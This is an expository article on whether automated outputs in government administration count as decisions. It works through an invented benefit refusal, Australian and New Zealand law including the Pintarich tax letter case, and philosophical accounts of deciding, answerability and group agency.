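# When an automated output counts as a decision: authority, responsibility and review

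## What the question is and the terms needed to answer it

Automated decision-making is the usual name for using computer systems in settling questions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, how much tax a household owes, or who gets a loan. Governments have done this on a large scale for decades. In the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), the minister responsible for one ministry says it makes millions of decisions a year, many of them straightforward. In Britain, a legal charity's register of the algorithmic tools that public bodies use in administrative decisions had 55 entries by 2025, according to Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state*. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about when such a result is somebody's decision and when it is only a machine's output. The disagreement matters in practice because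 legal duties, rights of appeal and blame mostly attach to decisions.

In an invented case, Dora Finch applies for a disability benefit. The benefits statute gives the power to grant or refuse claims to the agency's Director of Claims, R. Holt, and contains nothing about computers. Finch fills in an online form about washing, dressing and walking. A program gives her answers a total of 11 points. Its developers have set it to refuse any claim below 12 unless a member of staff steps in, so it records a refusal, closes the file and prints a letter that carries Holt's name. Holt has never heard of Finch, and nobody at the agency opens her file before the letter reaches her.

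The refusal is an *output*, meaning anything a system produces, such as a score, a letter or a payment, whether or not it is anyone's decision. As a first definition, a *decision* is the settling of a practical question by a person or body that can answer for how they settled it. A critic could object that closing the file settles Finch's question even if nobody can answer for it.

*Authority* is the power, under law or an organisation's rules, to settle a question with binding effect. Holt has this power, but that does not establish whether a program may exercise it for him. An *accountable party* is a person or organisation that must explain and justify a result to someone who can impose consequences, as Holt or the agency might have to do before a tribunal. A *default rule*, such as the 12-point cut-off, fixes the result unless someone intervenes.

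*Prior review* means that a person examines the refusal before it takes effect. *Later review* means that the agency itself, a tribunal or a court reconsiders it afterwards. Finch has had no prior review, and she will get later review only if she asks for it. That review would probably stay inside the agency. Internal reconsiderations determine many more social security, immigration and tax claims than courts and tribunals do, according to the *Fourteenth Programme of Law Reform* (2025) of the Law Commission of England and Wales.

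### Three questions to put to the refusal

1. Has an accountable party accepted responsibility for the refusal, in the sense of knowingly taking it on, as opposed to having others assign it afterwards?
2. Does a law or rule state the authority behind the refusal, or does the agency merely assume it?
3. Did a default rule produce the refusal without anyone reviewing it?

Finch's refusal does badly on all three questions because Holt has taken no responsibility for it, the statute gives the power to Holt and not to a program, and the cut-off ran unattended. The questions come from separate literatures (philosophical work on agency, administrative law, and studies of how people check machine results), and no established legal test appears to combine them. Small changes to the story show that the questions can have different answers, so no single one is enough.

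Suppose Holt has signed a memo promising to answer to any tribunal or parliamentary committee for every refusal the program issues. He has accepted responsibility in advance for results he will never see. He still hasn't looked at Finch's file, and the statute still doesn't let a program refuse claims in his place. Some people will feel that the memo makes the refusal Holt's decision, while others will think he has promised to take the blame for something he did not decide.

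Now suppose there is no memo, but a clerk reads Finch's file and the draft refusal before the letter goes out. She checks each answer against the medical evidence and agrees that 11 points is right. Many refusals that officials write by hand get less attention. But the clerk has no power to grant or refuse anything. If she had disagreed, she could only have left a note on the file, and nobody who would have to answer for the refusal knows it exists.

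If there were no clerk, and parliament itself enacted the 12-point cut-off with a clause authorising the agency to apply it by computer, the authority would be very clear. But nobody would have considered how the rule fits Finch, who may have lost a point because the form had no box for a condition that comes and goes, and nobody would have agreed to answer for the result. A defender of the refusal might reply that parliament decided her claim in advance and the program only did the sum. This is fairly convincing when the answer can be looked up in a register, but less so when the question is how a particular person manages from day to day.

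### What depends on the answer

If the letter records a decision, the agency may need a specific legal power to reverse it, and Finch is bound by it until someone overturns it. If the letter is only an output, her claim is arguably still open and Holt still has a duty to decide it. An Australian court had to decide much the same point about a computer-generated tax letter.

Whoever decides also tends to have a duty to give reasons. A recent example comes from Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability. *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) summarises amendments that require the agency running the scheme to tell a person that a debt exists and why, allow time for a response, and then explain how and why it decided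 to recover the money. In Finch's case, the full explanation of the result is that 11 is less than 12, but somebody would also have to justify the 12, and it isn't obvious who.

A person's right to challenge a result can depend on whether that result is classed as a decision. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a critical submission to an Australian Senate committee, describes government plans for the assessment that determines a disabled person's support and budget. The consultation papers classed that assessment as "an input into the decision to approve a plan" rather than a reviewable decision in its own right. According to the submission, a tribunal could then no longer change the plan directly and could only order the agency to assess the person again.

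Legislators can also let people challenge an outcome when nobody has made a decision. The same NDIS legislation, which passed on 19 August 2026 (NDIS, 2026), contains a default rule that does not require a computer. If the agency has not decided within 90 days whether to reassess someone's plan early, the law treats the request as refused, and the person can seek review. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing presents this as a remedy for cases where the agency makes no decision. So Finch could have a right to appeal a result that nobody decided, and a right of appeal does not prove that anyone made a decision.

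Blame is harder to place. If the refusal is Holt's decision and it is wrong, the fault is at least partly his. If it isn't his decision, the fault is spread among the people who chose the cut-off, designed the form and let the program run unattended, as Australians found with Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts. Scale makes the problem worse. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a guide for officials who commission Australian legislation, lists among the risks of automation a large volume of inaccurate decisions in a short period. Unlike a clerk's misjudgment of Finch, a badly chosen cut-off harms everyone who scores 11.

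### Kinds of automated system

Finch's program applies written rules. Someone chose the questions, the points and the cut-off, and anybody with the points table and her form can redo the sum. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, describes a similar system that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation.

The developers of a system that learns patterns from data would instead give it thousands of old claims and their results, and a training procedure would adjust the system's internal numbers until its predictions matched those results reasonably well. Finch's form would then yield an estimate, say a 31 per cent chance that she qualifies, and nobody could identify the row in a table where she lost her point. Someone must still choose the cut-off that turns this estimate into a refusal, so this version also has a default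 rule, which applies after the estimate is made.

How much this difference matters depends on what the statute requires. Brennan and colleagues contrast two imaginary benefits. The first goes to anyone whom a particular database lists as a citizen, which a program can check at least as accurately as a clerk. The second goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, which requires a judgement about each person. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel groups such judgements with discretion, and its examples include whether to start an investigation and whether someone is a "fit and proper person". Strictly, *discretion* is a power to choose among several lawful results by weighing the circumstances of the case. An official who must pay everyone at risk of poverty has to judge who is at risk, but has no discretion over whether to pay them.

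Brennan and colleagues doubt that either kind of system can handle questions like the second one. They argue that written rules treat unusual cases like ordinary ones, and that pattern-based systems rarely give a nuanced assessment of an individual. The first point is nearly true by definition for simple rules, since a rule cannot account for a fact its writers left out. The second is a claim about performance, and it could stop being true as systems improve. They present it in their submission as a general judgement, without test results. Better performance alone would not settle who is responsible for the result.

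Systems also differ in their relation to the official. Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions affecting Individuals*, distinguishes administrative action produced by an automated process from action that passes through a machine before it is complete. In the simplest case, an advisory system gives its output to an official who may accept or reject it, while a system that replaces the official sends the outcome letter itself.

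Real arrangements often fall in between. Australia's aged-care assessment tool classifies older people for funding from data that human assessors collect. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the assessors could not override the tool. By March 2026, people had requested 834 reviews of its results, which shows discontent but doesn't measure how often the tool was wrong.

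Press reports described a similar design for the NDIS. An assessor would interview the disabled person, software would generate the plan, and staff could not amend it, only request a new assessment with different inputs. A spokesperson for the agency called this "not an automated system", because trained assessors would conduct the assessments. Brennan and colleagues called it the very definition of an automated system. The two sides are looking at different stages of the process, and the spokesperson has a fair point about the interview. But if the clerk interviewed Finch in person and typed in her answers, she would still get the program's 11. For the question of who decides, the critics' test seems better. Under that test, a person's involvement reduces automation only if that person has real power over the outcome.

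### What the phrase "automated decision-making" assumes

Statutes and policy papers often call what a computer program produces a "decision" and rarely use a neutral word such as "output". Australia's social security law has provided since 2001 that the "Secretary may arrange for use of computer programs to make decisions", as the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* recounts, and by 2024 Australian legislation contained 46 such provisions. From 10 December 2026 Australian companies' privacy policies will have to cover types of decisions made by computer programs, according to techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). Even the Commonwealth Ombudsman's definition of an AI system, taken from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, lists decisions among a system's outputs, along with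 predictions and recommendations.

New Zealand's minister described the 2026 change to benefits law as "delegating straight-forward decision-making to an automated process". *Delegation* ordinarily means that a holder of authority grants someone else the power to exercise it, and a program is not a person. The minister may have been speaking loosely, but taken literally, the description assumes that a program can be given authority, which is part of the question here.

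The phrase is also very broad. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel applies it to any computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision-making process, including data matching and summaries for an official to read. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) defines it as the use of digital technologies to "assist" decision-making. Under definitions like these, the phrase covers both Finch's refusal and a summary that an official reads and ignores, so it can't be used to distinguish cases where a machine took the official's place.

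The NDIS Bill went further than most by introducing the term "evaluative determination" for three things that the use of a computer program might involve. iTnews quotes these as a discretion "being exercised", an evaluative judgement "being made" and a state of mind "being formed". These phrases don't specify who exercises the discretion, makes the judgement or forms the state of mind. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* describes a more modest role for the computer systems, which handle "some administrative tasks", such as processing claims and payments.

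Drafters can answer this complaint with a *deeming provision*, a legal rule that treats something as a fact. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel explains that provisions of this kind typically name a responsible person and treat the system's decision as "taken to be made by the nominated person". If the benefits statute had one naming Holt, the refusal would be Holt's decision in law, and Finch would know whom to name in her appeal. But that would not mean Holt had considered her claim. Drafters would also have less need of such a provision if a program's result already counted as an official's decision without it.

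Courts have not simply accepted that an automated output counts as a decision. Huggins (2021), in *Addressing Disconnection*, finds that they have emphasised a human mental process as a criterion of a valid decision, while many automated results involve little or no human input. In European data protection law, the meaning of "automated decision" is disputed, and Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) centre their analysis in *Automated Decisions* on that question. For England and Wales, the Law Commission regards a more basic question as unanswered: whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to discharge a particular statutory function.

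## What a person or an organisation does when it decides

Huggins found that courts look for a human mental process behind a decision, which requires judges to have some idea of what that process is. Philosophers of action, who study how the things people do differ from the things that happen to them, have argued about it for decades, mostly with individual people in mind. Their accounts lead to different conclusions about whether anyone decided Dora Finch's claim, and under a few of them software or organisations could decide.

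### Forming an intention

Many philosophers follow Alfred Mele in treating a decision as an act. In *Deciding*, Mele (2003) argues that this act is mental and momentary, and that in it a person forms an intention to do something. An intention is a commitment to a plan, not just an opinion about which plan is best, so someone can conclude that she ought to see a dentist without having decided to go.

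The word "momentary" separates deciding from the thinking that comes before it, which may take weeks. Mele also holds that people decide only when they are uncertain what to do. In *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, Mele (2018) describes arriving at his office one morning and unlocking the door. He intended to unlock it, but he never decided to, because he had no doubt about what to do. He acquired the intention passively, which means only that he performed no act of forming it.

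On this account, people do many things on purpose without deciding to do them. In a survey that Mele describes in the same article, about 97 per cent of 202 participants agreed that a driver who presses the accelerator when the light turns green does so intentionally. But she does not decide to press it if she has no doubt about what to do.

If a clerk rather than a program had added up Finch's points, looked up the cut-off and posted the refusal, without ever being in doubt about what to do, then on Mele's account the clerk wouldn't have decided the claim either. Whoever settled on 12 when 10 or 13 was still possible did decide something. Mele allows for decisions about later actions, such as deciding today to write a blurb for a friend's book tomorrow, and such a decision could cover a whole class of future claims. But the resulting intention concerns claims below 12 points in general,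 and nobody formed an intention about Finch.

Some philosophers doubt that people actively form intentions. Galen Strawson describes most decisions as a rational reflex, in which reasoning reaches its conclusion and leaves the person with an intention. In *Deciding as Intentional Action*, Shepherd (2014) gives what he considers the best reason for this doubt before replying to it. A basketball player who takes a hook shot has a definite idea of the shot, and that idea guides his movements. A player who is still deciding whether to shoot intends only to decide what to do, and that intention can't guide him towards one answer over the other. A desire to do whatever is best doesn't help, because he would still have to work out what is best, and thinking about the options can change what he prefers. It is therefore hard to see how he controls which decision he makes, and if he doesn't control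 it, the decision seems to happen to him.

Shepherd replies that deliberating is a skill, like dancing. A woman who dances freely to a song intends only to dance. She has not planned to swivel her hips, but she still does it on purpose, because it comes from her intention to dance, her practised movements and her attention to the music. Someone who intends to decide what to do also has practised operations, such as imagining and comparing, and Shepherd counts forming an intention as another. The person deciding attends to an option, recognises that it is time to settle on it, and forms an intention whose content comes from that option. Shepherd adds that his opponents usually accept that the earlier steps of deliberation can be intentional actions, so they need a special reason to treat the last step differently.

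Shepherd seems to show how deciding could be an action. But much of his evidence that people control their mental operations comes from experiments in which they learned to change their brain activity by watching a display of it, and those experiments did not test how people form intentions. If Strawson is right instead, sceptics about machines can no longer object that software's processing simply runs through to a result, since most human decisions would do the same.

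Shepherd's description of deliberation also provides a test of whether software deliberates. Drawing on the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, he requires that a system can recombine its representations into new thoughts and can do so without prompting from its surroundings. Random mind-wandering would meet both conditions, so he adds that the activity must aim at an action that fits the relevant constraints.

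Finch's program fails this test, and one of Shepherd's examples helps show why. Dave is choosing between skimmed and whole milk, and has forgotten that he promised his wife to stop buying whole milk. The promise is relevant to his decision even though he overlooks it, and he would later admit that he had deliberated badly. Finch's condition, which comes and goes, is relevant to her claim in the same way. A careless clerk might overlook it, but the program has no way to look for it.

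Software built on a large language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text, is a harder case. It can combine ideas in ways its developers did not list, and if they let it work through many steps without prompting, it can search a file for facts beyond those requested on a form. It arguably meets much of Shepherd's description of deliberation, but whether it then forms an intention is a separate dispute.

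### Settling a question and answering for it

In *Reflection and Responsibility*, Pamela Hieronymi (2013) starts from responsibility. She argues that to do something intentionally is to have settled for oneself the question of whether to do it, and that when someone has settled a question, other people can rightly ask for her reasons. She calls this answerability. Someone who leaves a conference early might explain that there was nothing else worth seeing. This may be false, or a poor justification, but it is still her reason if she took it to count in favour of leaving and left because of it.

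People are answerable for what they do even when they had no reason for doing it. Hieronymi borrows a comparison from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If someone asks how much money you have in your pocket, "none" is an answer, but "I have no pockets" shows that the question rested on a mistake. Similarly, "no particular reason" answers the question of why you did something, while "I didn't know I was doing it" shows that the question was mistaken.

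If Finch asks R. Holt why he refused her claim, he can truthfully reply that he didn't know he was refusing it, so on Hieronymi's account he did not settle her question. He can still be to blame, because people are also responsible for things in their charge, such as a badly behaved dog or a car with worn brakes. The car's owner is open to criticism because she could have had the brakes checked and others rightly expected her to. Holt seems to be responsible for the program in the same way.

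Hieronymi argues that this kind of responsibility can't be the basic kind. People control their brakes and dogs through their actions, so something else must explain why they are responsible for the actions themselves. Otherwise each action would have to be controlled by an earlier one, without end. She argues that people are responsible for an action because it shows how they settled a question, and so shows something of what they find true or worthwhile.

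Holt decided to stand behind the program when he signed the memo promising to answer for every refusal, and a tribunal can ask him why he did. He might cite the program's speed or its low error rate. But whether to refuse Finch is a separate question, and neither reason concerns her, so the memo perhaps changes less than he hopes.

Finch's program can print a record of its arithmetic, which explains the result. But a reason in Hieronymi's sense is a consideration that somebody took to count in favour of acting, and nothing suggests that the program took the arithmetic that way. A language model asked to explain a refusal could write a fluent paragraph about the medical evidence. The paragraph might describe what produced the refusal, or it might only be plausible text composed afterwards. Hieronymi allows that people can be sincerely mistaken about their own reasons, so an unreliable explanation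 doesn't settle whether the model is answerable. The more important issue is whether anything in the system amounts to a view of what is true or worth doing, which others could judge to be fair or callous. Calling Finch's program callous would only be a figure of speech. If the same is true of every system, automated results may leave what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where nobody is properly to blame.

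Part of Hieronymi's argument supports the case for software. She denies that settling a question requires discretion, by which she means the freedom to do something for any reason one likes (a broader idea than legal discretion). For example, a man might not want to marry, but have a partner who would be happy if he merely intended to. However much he wants to please her, he can't form the intention for that reason, because only reasons in favour of marrying will produce it. People therefore lack this freedom over their own intentions. On this view, the fact that the program could only refuse at 11 points doesn't by itself show that it settled nothing.

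### Choosing and picking

Having reasons for a result also separates choosing from picking, a distinction that Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser drew in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing* that people choose when their preferences determine what they take, and pick when they are indifferent between the options. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest who may take only one sweet from a bowl of apparently identical ones. The guest has a reason to take a sweet but no reason to prefer any particular one. Ullmann-Margalit adds that people can also pick when the stakes are high, provided their reasons for the options are balanced.

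Mele thinks that picking can still be deciding. In the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet's experiments, volunteers flexed a wrist whenever they wished, and Mele treats their arbitrary selection of a moment as a decision. *The Concept of Picking* holds that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification, and that each is acceptable in the right circumstances. Someone who chooses has to give the reasons for the choice, and someone who picks has to show that the available reasons did not settle the matter.

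A program can easily produce an arbitrary result by generating a random number. This resembles a coin toss arranged by someone else, and *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes coin tosses from picking. Choosing is harder for software because it requires a preference. Finch's program treats 11 points differently from 12, but that difference is not a preference, just as a sieve has no preference for the small stones it lets through.

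The distinction affects what a public agency owes the people concerned. An agency with time to audit only 100 of 1,000 files that look alike may reasonably pick which ones, but it may not pick between granting and refusing Finch's claim. Something close to picking can still get into the rule. Suppose the medical evidence supports a cut-off somewhere between 10 and 13 points but gives no reason to prefer 12 to 11. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses hard cases of roughly this sort, in which there are reasons for every option but they don't determine which is best. Somebody had to settle on a number, and Finch lost her claim by one point. Strictly, picking requires indifference, and an agency is rarely indifferent between cut-offs that cost different amounts. If cost decided the matter, the agency should be able to say so when Finch asks why the number is 12.

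### Whether software can decide

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing in his 1976 book. According to Just Tech's summary, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he saw deciding as a computational activity that people can ultimately program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which can take in non-mathematical things such as emotion. On these definitions, the program decided Finch's claim without anyone choosing to refuse her. Weizenbaum's "choosing" is much closer than his "deciding" to what Mele and Hieronymi mean by a decision, so some of the apparent disagreement is about words.

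Weizenbaum also thought that people should never let computers make important decisions, because computers will always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom. The "always" is a prediction about technology, unless he meant that nothing a machine did could ever count as compassion. His moral advice might be right even if the prediction is wrong. Finch could reasonably want someone who knows what illness is like to consider her claim, however accurate the software is. That would be a reason not to let software make such decisions, but it would not show that software cannot make them.

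Boos (2024) points out in *Conceptualizing Automated Decision-Making in Organizational Contexts* that if a decision is an intentional choice, as Mele defines it, the phrase "automated decision-making" appears to contradict itself. An algorithm's instructions and input fix its output, so it has no real choice. It also seems to have no intentions, because intentions are mental states that represent a plan, and Boos finds it highly questionable that software literally represents anything.

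The point about choice is weaker than it looks, and less serious than the point about intentions. Hieronymi observes that earlier conditions seem to explain each human decision adequately too, and many philosophers accept this but still think that people decide. If fixed causes ruled out deciding, they could rule it out for Holt and the clerk as well.

Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by its function, whatever it is made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, the standard theory of agency is already functionalist in this sense. It holds that a being can act intentionally if it has the right functional organisation, so that its beliefs, desires and intentions would cause the right behaviour in the right way.

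The functionalist case for machine decisions builds on this. An intention represents a plan, ends deliberation and guides later conduct. Brain activity fills this role in people, but the role is defined without reference to brains. On this view, software that compares options in the light of reasons, settles on one and acts accordingly has formed an intention, and if it did so in response to an open question, it has decided. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* describes human decisions in similar computational terms, as a process that evaluates candidate policies and reduces uncertainty until a commitment stabilises. The paper concerns people's experience of agency, but a machine could in principle fit the description.

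Critics reply that a computer may behave as if it had beliefs and intentions without understanding or experiencing anything. Functionalists can answer that understanding also depends on what a system can do, and the two sides tend not to resolve this disagreement. Even philosophers who accept the standard theory disagree about how much it requires. Daniel Dennett thinks it is appropriate to ascribe mental states to something when this helps predict its behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of the theory also require internal states that really have the right content. The encyclopedia also notes that people tend to see desires and beliefs even in animated objects on a screen. Staff talking about what a program "wants" is therefore poor evidence that it has an intention.

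Functionalism gives little support to the claim that Finch's program makes decisions. Anyone with the points table can predict every refusal without supposing that the program believes or intends anything, so even Dennett's lenient test gives no reason to credit it with a decision. The claim would be much stronger for a system that read her medical reports, noticed that the form had left out a fluctuating condition and weighed this against the rules. Its behaviour would be hard to explain without mentioning something like reasons, and its defenders could fairly ask what more a decision requires.

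If the functionalists are right about the more capable system, it would settle practical questions, but a tribunal could not impose consequences on it as it can on Holt or the agency. The first definition of a decision in this reference would exclude the system because it requires a person or body able to answer for the result. A functionalist could fairly call that definition too narrow as an account of deciding. It may still be the more useful definition for Finch, who needs to find somebody who must justify the refusal and can put it right.

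### Decisions that no single person makes

Juries, cabinets and companies also decide things, and it isn't obvious whose mind the decision is in. Boos uses this to defend the phrase "automated decision-making". In her view, the organisation decides, and it uses the algorithm to solve its decision problem. She compares the algorithm to a fixed procedure that an indecisive diner devises for ordering from any menu. The procedure settles what the diner will eat, though it doesn't decide anything in the strong sense.

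Boos therefore replaces "intentional choice" with "action triggering choice". There must be at least two options, and the organisation must have a mechanism that will carry out the selected one. A speed camera in a 30 km/h zone qualifies, because it selects between a fine and no fine for each car, and any fine it selects is then issued. A program that sorts a company's customers into marketing groups does not qualify if nobody in the company has the job of acting on the groups.

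By this test the agency decided Finch's claim, since the program selected refusal and the file closed. The test also avoids the odd result that a clerk who strictly applies a rule decides nothing. But it seems too easy to pass, because it would count the refusal as a decision even if nobody with any standing in the agency had knowingly adopted the program's rule. The example of the diner is persuasive largely because she devised the procedure and intends to eat what it selects.

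Boos assumes that organisations can form intentions, which she describes as the prevailing view. Scholars have long applied theories of choice to groups, and Levi (1982) names the economist Kenneth Arrow's work as the best-known attempt. On Arrow's approach, a suitable group seeks to maximise some increasing function of its citizens' welfare, so the group's aims derive from facts about individuals. Other philosophers have argued that a group can have aims and judgements that differ from those of its members.

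In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), Peter French made an early case that a company can act for its own reasons. He argued that a company has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is a chart of positions and powers, which shows who takes part in which decisions. The other is a set of rules for recognising when a result counts as the company's, including its procedures and basic policies. In his example, three executives vote on whether an oil company should join a uranium cartel. French holds that the company joined for its own reasons if they voted in their official roles and the result fits the company's policy, even if each also had private motives. Critics object that this shows only how people talk about companies, and that only the executives have intentions.

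Christian List and Philip Pettit give a stronger argument in *Group Agency* (2011). They start from a puzzle about voting called the discursive dilemma. Suppose a benefit is payable only to someone who is both resident in the country and unfit for work, and a panel of three must decide a claim.

| Panel member | Resident? | Unfit for work? | Grant the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adeyemi | Yes | Yes | Yes |
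| Burns | Yes | No | No |
| Costa | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2 to 1) | Yes (2 to 1) | No (2 to 1) |

Each member reasons correctly from their own answers, but the majority accepts that the claimant is resident, accepts that she is unfit for work, and rejects the claim that follows from those two findings. If the panel votes only on the outcome, it refuses the claim, but if it votes on the conditions and then applies the rule, it grants the claim even though Burns and Costa would each have refused it.

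A refusal would be hard to explain to the claimant. Burns thinks she is fit for work and Costa thinks she is not resident, but the panel rejects each reason by two votes to one. A grant would be easier to justify because a majority supports both findings behind it, but the panel would then be paying a claim that most of its members think should fail. Neither procedure is obviously right, so a panel has to choose one.

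The conflict is uncommon on a panel of three. Each member can answer the two questions in four ways, so the panel has 64 possible combinations of answers, of which 6 produce the conflict. If all the combinations were equally likely, the conflict would arise in about 9 per cent of claims. Real opinions are not spread so evenly, so the figure only indicates that the conflict is not extremely rare.

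Changing the voting method doesn't get rid of the difficulty altogether. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet all of the following conditions when the questions are linked in this way:

- It works for every combination of consistent opinions that the members might hold.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles each question by the members' answers to that question alone, using the same method for every question.
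- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

Voting on the conditions does not meet the third requirement, because the answer to "grant the claim?" comes from the answers on the two conditions and not from the members' opinions about granting.

List and Pettit conclude that, to be consistent, a group must sometimes hold a judgement that most of its members reject. The group's judgements still depend on what its members think, but nobody can work out its view on a question just by counting their views on it. So granting the claim can be the panel's decision even though two of its three members would have refused. "The panel decided" refers to the result that all three must now treat as settled, which no member's own verdict provides. This is true even if, as a sceptic could say, the phrase is only shorthand for three people agreeing to follow a rule.

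### When software runs the procedure

Suppose the three members type in their answers, and a program counts the votes on each condition, applies the rule and prints a grant. This is still the panel's decision, because a clerk could do everything the program does by hand.

Now suppose a contractor, without telling the panel, changes the program to count votes on the outcome. The same opinions now produce a refusal. Two of the three members think the claim should fail, so the refusal matches their verdicts better than the grant did. It is still difficult to call the refusal the panel's decision, because the panel had adopted a different procedure. Whether a result is the panel's seems to depend more on whether the members adopted the procedure that produced it than on how many of them agree with it.

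The agency could also replace the members with three statistical models, trained on old claims, that happen to give the answers in the table. The same count would produce a grant, but the models have not agreed to follow a majority and will not have to defend the result to anyone. If the agency's governing board knowingly adopted the arrangement and treats its results as the agency's own, French's account supports calling the grant an agency decision. If a supplier installed it and nobody with the standing to adopt it did so, the grant looks like an output with no decision behind it.

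A functionalist can object that this gives the people too much importance. List and Pettit treat a group as an agent when it is organised so that it has something like beliefs and aims and acts on them. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List draws a parallel between such groups and AI systems. If the right organisation is enough for a panel, it could be enough for a set of models, whether or not anybody has adopted them.

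The objection may succeed against very capable systems, but it doesn't apply well to vote-counting. On List and Pettit's view, the agent is the panel, which has to keep its commitments consistent from one case to the next, and the voting rule is only something the panel uses. Three models that each answer two questions about a claim are closer to the voting rule than to the panel. Even if a more capable system did decide for itself, it wouldn't follow that the agency had decided, because one agent's decision becomes another's only through some further connection, such as a grant of authority or a promise to be bound.

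Even if Finch's agency fully adopted the 12-point rule, it would still differ from the panel. Burns and Costa disagreed with the grant, but both had considered the claimant's residence and her fitness for work. The discursive dilemma shows that a group can reach a result that most of its members reject, but not that it can decide a claim that no member has considered. If a tribunal asks the panel why it granted the claim, the panel can point to its findings about the claimant. Finch's agency can explain why it adopted the rule, if it ever did, and can add that Finch scored 11, but it has no finding about how she manages when her condition is at its worst.

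## Whether a decision needs a thinking official

Finch's claim was refused without any finding about her condition. Whether that refusal still counts as a decision depends partly on whether the law expects somebody to have thought about her claim. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a letter that a tax officer had produced from a template and not read. Two of the three appeal judges held that the letter recorded no decision on the disputed point, because nobody had reached the conclusion it expressed. The third thought it did record a decision, because anyone outside the tax office would have taken it for one.

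### The letter

Joseph Pintarich had failed to file his tax returns on time for four years, and by 10 November 2014 he owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $821,000 was tax and about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation may do this if satisfied, for example, that special circumstances exist or that a waiver is otherwise appropriate. The Commissioner had delegated the power to a Deputy Commissioner, and Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, could use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

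Celantano asked the accountant for more information and spoke to Pintarich by telephone in early December. Celantano noted at the time that Pintarich was to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. But Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February 2015 it would all be over and done with. Pintarich asked for this in writing so that he could take it to his bank.

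On 8 December Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system generated a letter under the Deputy Commissioner's name, and it was sent without Celantano reading it. In the letter the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, as a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. This was $17,352.68 more than the tax and $317,672.29 less than the whole debt. Celantano could not explain in court how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. According to Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, the system did not let him change the text or the interest calculation.

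Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money and paid on time. In February, Celantano told the accountant that he was still reviewing the request about the interest. In May 2015 the office refused to waive most of it and demanded $344,604.90. It later said the December letter was "issued in error". In May 2016 it waived part of the interest, partly because the letter had led Pintarich to borrow.

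Pintarich asked the court to set aside the 2016 decision. Both sides accepted that if the office had already decided in December 2014 to waive the interest, it had no power to make a less generous decision later. The court therefore had to decide whether the letter recorded such a decision.

### A conclusion and an outward act

Pintarich lost at the first hearing, in the Federal Court of Australia (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2017). The judge thought the payout figure covered only the tax and the interest that would build up before the payment date. He added that a more generous reading would not have helped Pintarich, because a decision required Celantano to have deliberated on the request, which Celantano had not done.

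All three appeal judges disagreed with him about the wording and held that, on its natural reading, the letter offered to clear the whole debt. But the majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that this still did not amount to a decision to waive the interest, because such a decision needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it.

They took this test from Justice Finn's judgment in *Semunigus* (1999), a refugee case. A member of the Refugee Review Tribunal had signed his decision on 12 June 1998 and handed it to the tribunal's registry. Later that day, the applicant's adviser sent in further arguments. The registry did not write to the applicant until 18 June. Finn held that the member had already finished with the case when the new arguments arrived. He wrote that making a decision involves reaching a conclusion through a mental process and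 then performing an overt act that makes the conclusion final, so that the decision-maker can no longer reopen it at will.

Nobody in *Semunigus* doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the case. The dispute was about the outward act, and Finn offered his description of a decision only "for present purposes". Moshinsky and Derrington acknowledged that *Pintarich* raised a different issue, but saw no reason not to apply the description to a tax waiver. Other judges had cited Finn's description with approval, including a 2017 bench with Justice Kerr, who dissented in *Pintarich*.

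Pintarich did not contest the first judge's findings of fact, which made the mental process very hard to establish. Celantano testified that he had made no decision about the interest because he believed he lacked the authority. An internal policy limited waivers by officers of his rank to $75,000, and the letter would have waived more than four times that. His legal authorisation had no such limit, so he was mistaken. He still treated the question as open in April 2015, when he sent a more senior officer a memorandum recommending that the office refuse most of the request. The majority accepted that he had reached a conclusion about giving Pintarich time to pay, but treated that as a separate matter.

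An official's testimony about what he was not thinking would be weak evidence on its own when his employer stands to gain from it, but Celantano's note supported his account. Even so, the recipient of such a letter can't easily tell whether it binds the sender. If Celantano had meant to waive the interest, he could have sent exactly the same letter, and under the majority's test it would have been a decision.

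The test requires little thought from the official. A clerk who totals Finch's points and posts the refusal has reached a conclusion, even if she was never in doubt and so, on Mele's account, decided nothing. Finch's actual refusal still fails the test because nobody reached a conclusion about her claim.

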